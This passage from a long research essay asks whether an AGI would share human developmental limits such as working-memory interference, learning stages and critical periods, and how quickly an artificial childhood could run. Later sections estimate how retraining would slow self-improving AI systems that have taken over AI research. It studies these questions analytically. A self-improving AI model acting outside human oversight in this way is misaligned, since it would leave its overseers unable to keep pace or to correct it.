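GPT-5.5 seems to have done this by working in sequence. It writes out its reasoning in tokens before answering, and Wick used the token count to measure effort. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter, but almost no more when colour alone was enough to find the target. People's response times follow the same pattern. In a harder task, finding a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5's average rose from about 80 tokens for four letters to 422 for thirty-two when there was no T.

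Opus's results are harder to explain. It found the black T every time while writing only three or four tokens, however many letters there were. It may have compared all the letters at once, or it may have done some of the work in sequence inside the network, which token counts would not show. But when asked whether a set of vertical bars included a tilted one, Opus was right on only 51 of the 100 trials where it did not. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on those trials but used far more tokens than on the reverse task. So Opus still has some limits of this kind, but on different tasks from people, who easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones.

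The models also searched differently from people. People need extra time for each additional letter, and this extra time is about 2.8 times as long when the target is absent, because they have to check more letters. The models instead spent more extra effort per letter when the target was present. Wick suggests that they may find a target and then justify their answer, but stop early when they decide there is none. Their search resembles human search in its overall shape, but probably uses a different procedure.

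The counting results are less conclusive. Opus was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%, but they never had to count more than four Ts among the other letters. The sharp drop in 2024 came at six objects, so this test does not show whether the newer models have overcome it.

### Interference in language models

Text causes similar problems. A language model may not be able to use everything in its very large context. *Unable to Forget* (2025) presents evidence that a model's effective capacity depends on how well it resists interference from other information, rather than on the length of its context. Telling models in plain language to deal with the interfering information helped only slightly. People cope better because they can actively drop old associations before they learn new ones.

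Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked for the cause using a standard memory test. The test-taker sees a series of items and has to say whether each one matches the item N places earlier. Like people, language models do worse as N increases, and matches in neighbouring positions mislead them most often. This could happen because the model attends to the wrong position, or because it attends to the right one but other items corrupt its answer.

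Gong tested 15 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When the models missed a match, the parts of the network that did the task had usually found the right item, so interference was the main problem. Very small single-layer networks had trouble finding the right item, but adding a second layer solved that. That difficulty therefore depended on the network's design, while interference appeared in all three model families Gong tested. The models were small compared with the leading ones, and larger models might resist interference better.

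### Which limits an AGI would keep

Interference is the limit an AGI is most likely to share with people. It appears in brains, in networks with a few hundred units and in language models. A good explanation is that any system that uses one representation for several purposes risks confusion when it needs that representation for two of them at once. A system could avoid this risk by using a separate representation for each purpose, but it would then learn slowly and generalise badly.

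Specific limits, such as a limit of four or five objects in working memory, are much less general. They depend on how finely a system can distinguish things, how many layers it has, which of its own representations it uses and how people trained it. The exact size of human working memory is therefore probably a biological accident, even if the tendency to interference is not.

Systems can also avoid interference by taking longer. A person counts one by one or writes notes, and a model writes out its reasoning. For both, the limit mainly affects how long a task takes, not whether they can do it. But a machine has more options, such as dividing a picture among copies of itself or keeping an exact record of everything it has seen. The limit will matter most when there is no time to work in sequence, as when a robot has to react to several people moving at once.

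This gives some support to step 3 of the argument from shared constraints, but not through step 2. The vision models of 2024 had not developed as people do, but they had a limit much like the human one because they used a similar solution to a similar problem. An AGI might have the limit for the same reason, and that would not show that it resembled people in other ways.

The limit also gives little support to step 4, because a system that can change its own training can decide how much its tasks share representations. Ravi and colleagues built a simple agent that estimates how much reward it would earn by learning tasks one at a time and by learning to do them together, then trains in whichever way looks better. A self-improving AGI could make the same choice for each of its abilities. It might share representations while learning a new skill, then separate them once it needed to use that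 skill alongside others.

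## Whether learning machines pass through stages and sensitive periods

Engineers don't design image classifiers or language models to develop in stages or to have sensitive periods. If these systems still learn in stages, or if poor early training does them lasting damage, then some developmental constraints come from learning itself, and an AGI that learns may have them too. How far that supports step 2 depends on what machines and children have in common. Both might learn in stages but in different orders, or in the same order for different reasons. For example, one might need each skill to learn the next, while the other only encounters the material in that order.

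### Why a network learns some things first

The clearest theory of stages concerns deep linear networks, the simplest networks with more than one layer of connections. Their layers only multiply and add, so they cannot compute anything that a single layer could not, but they learn differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives the mathematics of this learning and shows long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the same theory in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain how children learn about kinds of things.

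In one of their examples, a network has to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, but only the canary can fly and only the salmon can swim. The theory breaks such data into patterns, such as the difference between animals and plants or between birds and fish. Each pattern has a strength, s, which measures how much of the data it accounts for. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the bird–fish pattern because it involves all four items.

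Let a be the strength the network has so far given to a pattern. During training, a grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the pace of learning. Growth is slow at first because each layer changes in proportion to the strength of the other, and both start out weak. It speeds up as they get stronger, then stops when a reaches s and no error remains. Solving the equation gives

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

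where a₀ is the starting value. If a₀ is very small, the network learns nearly all of the pattern in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/a₀)

so a pattern that is twice as strong takes only a little more than half as long.

Suppose the animal–plant pattern has strength 4 and the bird–fish pattern has strength 1. In the network, both strengths start at 0.001, and τ is 100 passes through the data. The network takes about 207 passes to learn the strong pattern and 691 to learn the weak one. The table compares its progress with that of a shallow network, which has one layer and learns both patterns at the same pace.

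| Passes | Animal–plant, deep network | Bird–fish, deep network | Either pattern, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | under 1% | 39% |
| 100 | 43% | 1% | 63% |
| 150 | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| 300 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 500 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

After 150 passes, the deep network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but hardly distinguishes a salmon from a canary. It therefore starts to predict that salmon can fly, and corrects the mistake only when it learns to distinguish birds from fish. Children also believe things that nobody has taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues proved that a shallow linear network never goes through such a phase.

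In the equation, a pattern's progress depends only on its own strength, so the network does not have to learn the strong pattern before the weak one. Without any animal–plant pattern in the data, it would still take 691 passes to learn the difference between birds and fish. The regular order that the theory explains therefore differs from serial dependence, in which a learner must learn one thing before another, as a child needs to learn addition before multiplication.

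The order also depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues show that if middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ sharply enough from each other, the distinction between them becomes the strongest and the network learns it first. That might help explain why people learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Whoever chooses a machine's data can therefore change the order of its stages.

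### Stages in larger networks

The theory assumes slow learning from small random weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that mathematicians have proved similar results for some two-layer nonlinear networks, but not for the full training of deeper ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that plateaus and jumps best describe early learning and simple problems.

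Experiments have found stages in transformers, the networks behind language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers. After training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict what came next. At the same point, the models developed induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then. An induction head uses the output of a simpler component in an earlier layer, so the simpler component has to develop first, a serial dependence that nobody planned.

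*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) found stages in transformers that had to work out the hidden rules connecting a set of stones. For many training passes, their accuracy stayed at 12.5%, the rate for guessing among eight options. Then they learned to narrow the choice to four stones, and soon afterwards to pick the right one. The stages changed with the training settings, and under some settings the later ones never appeared during training.

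Some apparent stages, like the sudden ability to add, may come from all-or-nothing scoring. Kendiukhov reports that some researchers explain all sudden abilities this way, while others still find jumps when they use smoother measures. The evidence that networks behave in stages is good, but even a real jump in overall performance need not involve a sudden change in any one component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which many components gradually turn into something like induction heads, and their combined effect produces the sharp change.

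### Early damage that lasts

A sensitive period is a stricter constraint than a stage, because a learner who misses it cannot simply catch up later. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained neural networks on blurred images to imitate the cataracts that can permanently harm a baby's sight. The networks had to recognise objects in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers first blurred each photograph by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. After a certain number of passes through the blurred photographs, they switched to clear ones for another 160 passes, enough for a network to finish learning.

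Networks that saw blurred photographs for longer than the first 40 to 60 training passes ended up much less accurate, making up to three times the normal number of errors. The researchers then kept the blurred phase to 40 passes and varied when it began. The blurring did the most harm when it began at about pass 30, when the networks normally learn fastest, and little or none later on. Kittens show a similar pattern when experimenters cover one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

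Starting with upside-down photographs or scrambled labels did no lasting harm. The networks soon recovered, just as adults adapt when experimenters turn their view of the world upside down. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less damage than blurring them, because noise taught the networks nothing about real images, while blur wrongly taught them that images have no fine detail.

Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly a network's answers depended on its connections. This dependence rose quickly and then fell, even while accuracy kept improving, and the networks were most vulnerable to blur when it was high. Blur removed the detail that the lower and middle layers normally process, so the networks came to depend mostly on the top layer. Networks that were switched to clear photographs early enough came to rely on the middle layers again, but those switched late hardly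 changed in how much they relied on each layer.

Some early blur may be useful. Babies have poor eyesight at birth, and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) suggests that the lack of detail encourages the brain to combine information from larger areas and form more robust representations of whole objects. If so, the harm comes from blur that lasts too long.

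### Two eyes without any biology

The usual explanation for sensitive periods is that chemical changes make an ageing brain less able to form new connections. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but some detail of their design might have a similar effect. To rule this out, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed almost all such details by building linear networks with two pathways from input to output, like two eyes. Each network added the two pathways' outputs together, so the pathways could divide a pattern between them in any proportion.

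The researchers blocked one pathway for 15 of 1,000 passes. When they did this at the very start, the open pathway learned more of the pattern, and the blocked one never caught up. When they waited until pass 100, the block made almost no difference.

The reason is easiest to see when each pathway has two layers. If a and b are the strengths of the two pathways, they grow at the rates

da/dt = 2a(s − a − b)/τ

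db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)/τ

so both always grow by the same percentage. Suppose s is 1, both pathways start at 0.001, and the experimenter blocks b until a has reached 0.1. The open pathway is now 100 times as strong as the other, and because they grow by the same percentage from then on, it stays 100 times as strong. When they have learned the whole pattern, the open pathway has 99% of it. A late block has no effect because a + b already equals s, so nothing is left to learn.

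An early lead matters more in deeper networks, because each layer's growth depends on the strengths of all the other layers in its pathway. In simulations of networks with 2 to 13 layers, the same short block had a larger effect on the deeper ones. Achille and colleagues had also found that extra layers made blur more harmful.

The data matter too. A block in the middle of training affected only the weaker patterns, which the network had not yet learned. When the researchers also permanently removed one pattern from the open pathway, the blocked pathway later learned only that pattern. In a different kind of linear network, early training on one task could impair later learning of another. This happened when unreliable features from the first task fit the new data well enough that further training did little to push the network toward better ones.

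Kleinman and colleagues conclude that sensitive periods may be fundamental to learning and not an accident of biology. Their equations do show that these periods can arise without biology. But in the two-pathway network, the early block changed only which pathway learned the pattern, and the network still learned all of it. This result is a good model of a person who loses sight in one eye and sees normally with the other, but it does not show that a bad start must leave a general learner less capable.

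### Learning a second language

Language is the most familiar human example of a sensitive period. Adults usually find a new language harder to learn than children do, but they rarely forget their first one, even after moving abroad. Children can forget theirs completely. Some Korean children adopted by French families later did not recognise Korean, although they had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) notes that deaf people who first encounter American Sign Language late tend to become less proficient in it. Researchers disagree about whether the brain loses flexibility on a biological schedule or because learning itself gradually fixes its connections.

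If learning alone were enough to cause this trouble, language models should have it too. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, using two kinds of model, each with about 130 million parameters. They trained the models on 600 million tokens of each language, from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, in six passes. Some models alternated between English and either German or Finnish from the start, like children in bilingual homes. Others began English only after finishing their training on the first language.

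The late learners did as well in English as the early ones, or slightly better, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They also forgot almost all of their first language unless they kept training on it. Training for 48 passes through each language instead of six did not help them retain the first.

The researchers could produce both human effects by making the models less flexible. Once a model had learned its first language, they trained it to minimise

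error on the second language + λ × penalty

where the penalty increased when the model changed connections that mattered for the first language. With a large λ, the model kept its first language but learned very little of the second. A single cause, reduced flexibility, can therefore explain both why adults remember their first language and why they struggle with another. But in these models it did not develop by itself.

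One successful learner without a critical period is enough to refute the claim that every successful learner must have one, but it is much weaker evidence that the human critical period is innate, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier researchers had seen tiny networks become fixed through learning alone, and modern networks may avoid this because they have spare capacity.

These models learned only from text, which leaves out the sounds of a language, where early experience seems to have its most lasting effects. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training speech recognisers on one language and then switching abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German soon fell to 25.9%, about the same as for scrambled input. The models became about as accurate in French as models trained only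 on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

However, the lowest four of the twelve layers that processed the sound still showed traces of the first language. Models with this early experience relearned the language 14% faster than models without it learned it, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers. Similarly, adults who were born in Korea and grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn Korean sound distinctions unusually fast. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level representations resist change because higher-level ones depend on them.

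That would also explain why blur did lasting damage in Achille's experiments but scrambled labels did not. Blur affects the lowest level of vision, while labels matter only at the last stage of processing. These lasting traces may well have the same cause in humans and machines. But they helped the speech models and did not make them worse at French, so they do not explain why adults find new languages hard.

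### Whether the order is the human one

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) examines the order in which a language model learns to use verbs. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" can take a recipient after "to", while "go" and "walk" take a destination. A learner might learn the pattern for a whole class of verbs at once, or learn each verb separately and notice the similarities later.

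The researchers examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, at 450 points during its training. They gave it thousands of sentences that stopped just after "to the" and compared its predictions for the next word. The predictions began to differ between two classes of verbs 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs in the same class. For another two classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray" followed by "with the", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs then kept growing until training ended. A simple program that counted which words appeared near each verb separated individual verbs before it separated the classes.

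Other constructions also emerged abruptly, one after another. Jian and Manning measured gradual changes in the predictions rather than counting right answers, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these stages. The result also agrees with Saxe and colleagues' theory that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

It is less clear that children do the same. Some evidence suggests that they learn general rules early. They say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard from an adult. But young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard it with, which suggests that they start with examples. Jian and Manning think their model learns in the order expected of children, but researchers still disagree about what the human order is. The study also covered only one type of model, trained on web pages.

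The order can also depend on what a model reads. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained models on speech to children, conversations between adults, and written text. The models learned which verb made sense in a sentence before they could reliably match verbs to singular and plural subjects. The delay was longer for models trained on speech, especially speech to children.

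Individual words provide a better test, because thousands of parents have recorded which words their children say or understand. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) trained small models on three sets of text, some closer than others to what children hear. They used nine measures of when a model has learned a word, including how well it predicts the word where it belongs and avoids it where it does not. The order in which the models learned words did not correlate strongly with the children's order on any of the nine measures.

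In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) tested whether the order in which small models learn words helps predict when children learn them. They trained the models on transcripts of recordings from children's homes, then added the models' learning order to a formula that already accounted for how common and concrete each word is and for its part of speech. They judged the result by AIC, a score that falls as predictions improve but rises with each variable added. They had decided in advance to count the learning order as useful if it lowered the score by more than 2. Instead, the score rose by 0.66.

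They also tested whether a model trained on one child's surroundings could predict which words that child said. It could to a small extent, but a simple count of how often each word occurred predicted them slightly better. After they controlled for word frequency, the model's advantage disappeared.

A model that sees only transcripts cannot connect the word "cup" with actual cups, and the recordings contained at most 4.67 million words, far fewer than a child hears in the first few years. A machine with visual input and more experience might therefore follow children's order more closely. For now, the best-supported similarity is a tendency to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this tendency may have a common cause, which is that broad distinctions account for more of what any learner sees. Because that cause lies partly in the world, a machine could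 share it with children without having a mind organised like theirs.

### Children speed up

Children also differ from language models in how fast they learn. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this speed-up in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had filled in vocabulary checklists at least three times.

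In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, each hearing of a word counts for the same amount at any age, while a larger κ means that each hearing counts for more as the child gets older. Across the five datasets, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3.

Suppose a child of 20 months has a 20% chance of saying a certain word. Four months later, the child is 1.2 times as old. If κ were 1, the odds would also be 1.2 times as high, and the chance would rise to 23%. If κ is 10.6, the odds are about seven times as high, and the chance rises to 63%.

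Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models, the equivalent of κ was about 1, meaning their learning did not speed up. Models trained on progressively larger parts of the data did not speed up either.

There are two main explanations for why children's word learning accelerates. Their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they learn how to learn, using words and grammar they already know to work out new words. If the main cause is a maturing brain, the acceleration is at least partly biological, and a machine could do without it. If it is learning to learn, engineers might reproduce it, perhaps with the metalearning that Griffiths describes. The study does not settle which explanation is right. Simplified speech is probably not the cause, since parents do not adjust their language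 closely to a child's level, and giving models easier text first has not helped them.

The checklists recorded which words children said, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking. The models were also tiny by current standards. Much larger ones can pick up a new word from a few examples in their context, but usually only after training on far more language than any child hears. The comparison shows that ordinary training on a child's amount of language does not produce a child's pattern of learning, but it leaves open whether adult abilities require that pattern.

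### Starting again

A bad start can handicap a person for life, but engineers who discover that a network had one can discard it and train another. The new network will have the same sensitive period, so it will still need good data at the right time. If the engineers saved a copy of the original network before the damage occurred, they may be able to resume from there instead of starting over.

A less drastic remedy, resetting the learning rate, often works. The learning rate sets how much a network changes at each step, and it usually falls over the course of such training. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment of Achille and colleagues and found the same kind of damage. The learning rate fell by 3% with each pass, so after 100 passes it was about a twentieth of its original value. When Pawlak reset it to the original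 value at the end of the blurred phase, the networks recovered almost completely.

Some of the damage therefore came from the engineers' learning-rate schedule, which makes a network less flexible as training goes on, much as biology may make a brain less flexible with age. The schedule doesn't explain all of the damage, because Achille and colleagues also found lasting damage when the learning rate stayed constant. Resetting the rate can also disturb things the network has learned correctly, because it allows larger changes.

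Both remedies depend on someone noticing the problem. Pawlak also trained networks on photographs that were damaged early in training, but only for some kinds of object. The networks later tended to mistake other objects for those kinds. Their overall accuracy could still be high, which made the fault hard to detect. Resetting the learning rate also helped less in this case. Engineers who do not know that some of their early data was bad may train a replacement on the same data and reproduce the fault.

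Retraining from scratch would be harder for an AGI that kept learning for years while it worked. Its replacement would lack everything it had learned since its original training, and might not recover all of it from records. The loss would be greater the more the AGI's abilities depended on its own history.

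## How far an artificial childhood could be shortened

The longer an AGI takes to learn, the more it matters that it might have to start again. Even if defenders of step 2 are right that an AGI has to learn in roughly the human order, with addition before multiplication, it might do so much faster than a child.

### A rough calculation

Some of what a child learns must be learned in order, because each lesson depends on the one before it. Much of the rest is practice that could come in almost any order, such as learning thousands of words and faces. Several copies of a machine might divide this practice and pool the results. Children also spend time waiting for seeds to sprout or teachers to answer, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait.

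Leaving waiting aside for now, the learning time is

T = T₀ × [s/v + (1 − s)/(v × n)]

where T₀ is the time a person takes, s is the serial share, v is how many times faster than a person each learner runs, and n is the number of learners. Suppose T₀ is 20 years, s is 0.1 and n is 1,000. At human speed, the serial part takes two years and the shared practice takes less than a week. At 100 times human speed, everything together takes about a week.

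These inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the serial share of a human childhood. The table shows how the result changes with s and v when there are 1,000 learners.

| Serial share | Human speed | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 days | 8 days | 19 hours |
| 10% | 2 years | 74 days | 7 days |
| 50% | 10 years | 1 year | 37 days |
| 100% | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |

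The learner's speed affects the length of an artificial childhood most. Even if every lesson has to wait for the previous one, a learner at 100 times human speed finishes a 20-year childhood in 73 days. The number of learners has the least effect, since using a million instead of a thousand would save about a week at most in any of these cases.

If just 1% of the 20 years consists of waits that can't be sped up and must come one after another, they take 73 days however fast the learner runs, and the one-week childhood becomes an 80-day one. To a learner running at 100 times human speed, a teacher's one-minute reply time would seem like an hour and 40 minutes. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a room that gives people extra time to think, finds surprisingly few uses for the room, partly because thinking is only one part of scientific work. The essay is more optimistic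 about a brain running on a computer, which would avoid most of the room's other drawbacks.

### How fast a machine might learn

Hall expected computers to keep improving at their historical pace, so that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on a machine of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. He calculated that it could take a college course in 10 minutes, write a book in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, including all the learning that work required. He also estimated that it could read an average book in one second, which is too fast, because a book that takes a person five hours would take the program 18 seconds. The ten-minute course includes homework and research, so it assumes that the program doesn't have to wait for a person to mark its homework.

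At that speed, even a completely serial 20-year childhood would take about a week. But Hall thought the first human-level AI would need one of the world's largest supercomputers to run at about human speed. He noted that people take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and gave this as one reason not to expect a sudden takeoff. On his figures, the first system might therefore learn slowly, though its successors would not.

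Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about speed. His essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) assumes that engineers will discover the brain's learning method and run it directly, without simulating neurons. He starts from Ajeya Cotra's estimate that simulating 30 years of a brain's activity would take about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about a tenth as many in 14 days of training. At that rate, the 30 years would take 140 days, which is about 80 times human speed.

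This speed comes from dividing one learner's computation among many chips, which works only if the chips can exchange signals fast enough. Figures from 2015 suggested that supercomputers still exchanged signals too slowly to simulate a brain even at human speed. Byrnes replied that most of the brain's connections are short, so most signals would stay within a chip. He added that chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still run the learner at 100 times human speed.

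It is less certain that dividing experience among copies would shorten an artificial childhood. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes imagined ten copies of a machine with the mind of an eight-year-old, each spending an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether engineers could then combine what the copies had learned into one model that was no worse than if it had done all ten activities in turn. He thought a machine-learning engineer would say yes, because networks already learn from many examples at once, while a biologist would say no, because brains did not evolve to do it. A commenter objected that animals cannot split and merge, so they provide no evidence about whether their way of learning would allow it.

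Byrnes was cautiously optimistic, as long as the copies studied different subjects and merged often, but he did not know whether this would reduce 30 years to 15, 5 or 2. With many copies at human speed, those times correspond to serial shares of about 50%, 17% and 7%, so the 10% in the calculation above could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like system to go from random starting connections to an adult level in "maybe a couple weeks". He assumes that greater speed, parallel learning and the removal of human inefficiencies will together make learning more than 100 times faster. Learning 100 times faster would shorten 20 years to 73 days, and shortening them to two weeks would require learning about 520 times faster.

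The estimate also assumes that an AGI would need little experience that has to happen in real time. Byrnes considers the possibility that it would have to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects and talking with people. Even 20,000 hours would take more than two years without a break, and a faster computer would not help. He thinks such a requirement is very unlikely, because videos, books and virtual worlds could provide most of the experience, with a little practice in the real world at the end. In support, he notes that people quickly learn to move around in virtual reality. That is weak evidence, since designers build virtual worlds for people who already know the real one, and moving from a virtual world to the real one may be harder.

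### Words heard and words read

By age three, a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words, according to Frank. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives 350 million for a college-aged person. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Knoche (2026) lists open language models trained on far more, about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Forty trillion tokens is about 30 trillion words, or roughly 300,000 times what a child has heard by age 13.

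Reading all this text does not take long. A leading model in early 2025 took about three months to train, according to the research group Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). But the text already existed. If a machine needed as many examples of gripping an egg or calming an angry customer, somebody would have to produce them. The gap between how many examples children and language models need therefore affects how much of an artificial childhood would be spent waiting for new ones.

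In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that the gap is close to a factor of a million, and he thinks it shows that machines learn inefficiently. Teaching a model a new skill, such as formatting documents, can take examples from hundreds of experts, even after the model has read most of what people have written. Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent many years learning how objects move and what people are likely to do, while a new network starts with almost nothing.

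Knoche supports this with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and spikes. With the main visual cues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, compared with less than two for the original. Removing similar cues from a related game hardly affected a learning program, which had never used them. People had seemed to learn the original game quickly mainly because they already knew so much about it.

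Patel replies that teenagers need at least a thousand times less data than self-driving cars, even counting everything they experienced before their first lesson. He also doubts that evolution supplied the missing knowledge, because the human genome is far too small to hold the connections of a trained network. Byrnes, in a comment on Knoche's essay, says it would be fairer to compare teenagers with a general learning program that had spent 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. He says nobody has such a program that could then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agrees that some algorithms are missing, but thinks that a program able to do this would also be too big for the computer in a car.

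Children also learn from their senses. Knoche estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes of data, compared with 80 terabytes for 40 trillion tokens of text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts from the homes of 20 families. Their version of GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67% of the time, but did no better than chance at choosing between plausible and implausible everyday situations. The lack of sensory data may help explain this, since a child can see what happens when a cup falls. The small amount of text may be another reason, because the transcripts contained only 2.8 million tokens, far less than a child hears.

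The difficulty with this explanation, as Patel and Byrnes both point out, is that people born blind or deaf are generally as intelligent as everyone else. If children learned efficiently because of the huge quantity of visual data they receive, blind children should be at a great disadvantage in most subjects, and they are not.

Size might matter too, since larger networks need less data. The brain has over 100 trillion connections, perhaps 10 or 20 times as many as a leading model. Patel answers with a formula that researchers have fitted to language models. It gives a model's prediction error as

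L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. In a model that balances size and data well, the two fractions are about equal. Making N infinite removes the first fraction, so the second can double without increasing the total error. If β is about 0.3, D can then fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. A bigger network of the same kind could therefore explain only a small part of a gap of 100,000 or more. The formula describes current networks, though, and brains may follow a different one.

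Machines can also learn more from each experience by practising in imagination. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, got a higher average score than people across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each, although people still beat it on several. Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice, so the number of real games a chess program needs is a poor measure of how efficiently it learns if it also plays millions of imagined ones. This objection matters less for the length of a childhood, because imagined practice doesn't require waiting for real events.

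The word counts alone are weak evidence that people have a better way of learning than models do, and *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison with children as only illustrative. But the intelligence of blind and deaf people, and the number of examples that trained models still need to learn a new skill, suggest that people do have one. Part of the advantage may come from choosing what to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that this could in theory explain all of it, but that what children choose does not look especially informative.

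If engineers discover a better learning method, an AGI might need no more experience than a child, and could get through most of it quickly. If they don't, it will need much more, but it can still learn quickly from text, simulations and other data that computers can supply in bulk. A shortage of data would cause long delays mainly in skills that require practice with real objects or people.

### One childhood for a million adults

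Because a company could copy an AGI, only the first would need a long upbringing. If that upbringing took 20 years and the company made a million copies, it would average about ten minutes per copy, so a long childhood would hardly slow the rest. Patel makes the same point about language models, whose makers can spread the cost of very inefficient training over billions of sessions.

Copies still need computers to run on. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates that raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI, which would mean that computers that trained a system for a year could then run several hundred million copies of it. At Byrnes's ratio they could run only about 20, so a company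 that raised a brain-like AGI would have to buy many more computers to run a million copies. Byrnes expects this to be affordable because he thinks each copy could run on something like a single gaming graphics card.

### A new childhood for each design

Copying a trained AGI avoids a new childhood as long as the design stays the same. If a self-improving AGI invents a better kind of network, what it has learned may not transfer to it, and the successor may have to learn from the beginning. Each round of self-improvement that changes the network this way would then include another childhood.

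Forethought has estimated how much a similar delay would slow AI systems that had taken over all AI research. In its central case without retraining, the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each generation must train from scratch, efficiency has to double a sixth time so that training also becomes twice as fast, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

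A simple simulation produced a larger delay. When AI took over the research while training still lasted 100 days, retraining increased the time for progress to reach its peak from about 5 months to about 16. When training started at 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that companies have already shortened training by the time AI takes over. Forethought describes all of this work as rough.

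These estimates assume that engineers can turn more efficient training into faster training by dividing the work among processors. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if they cannot. A developmental constraint would create this situation, because neither serial lessons nor waiting can be divided among processors. In the earlier example, ten generations that each took a week to raise would need about 74 days, but more than two years if 1% of each childhood were spent waiting.

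An AGI could reduce the delay in several ways. Some improvements, such as better tools or more efficient use of an existing network, need no retraining. The AGI could try new designs on a small scale and raise only the most promising one to adulthood, much as Byrnes expects engineers to do. It could also teach its successor at machine speed, so the successor would not have to wait for human teachers. Waiting for events in the physical world would be harder to avoid, although recordings of one generation's experience might reduce the wait for the next.

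Any remaining delay would give people more time to study each generation of systems before the next arrived. But it would only limit how quickly the systems diverged from people, and step 5 requires a limit on how far they could diverge.

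## Whether human-like learning would bring human-like motives

A difference in motives matters most for the risk of catastrophe. A machine that thinks strangely or far outperforms people is much less dangerous if it cares what happens to them. Some researchers hope that a brain-like AGI, which would use the main learning principles of the human brain, would care about people much as people care about each other. Others think it could learn as people do and still want something completely different.

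### Reasoning about a machine as if it were a person

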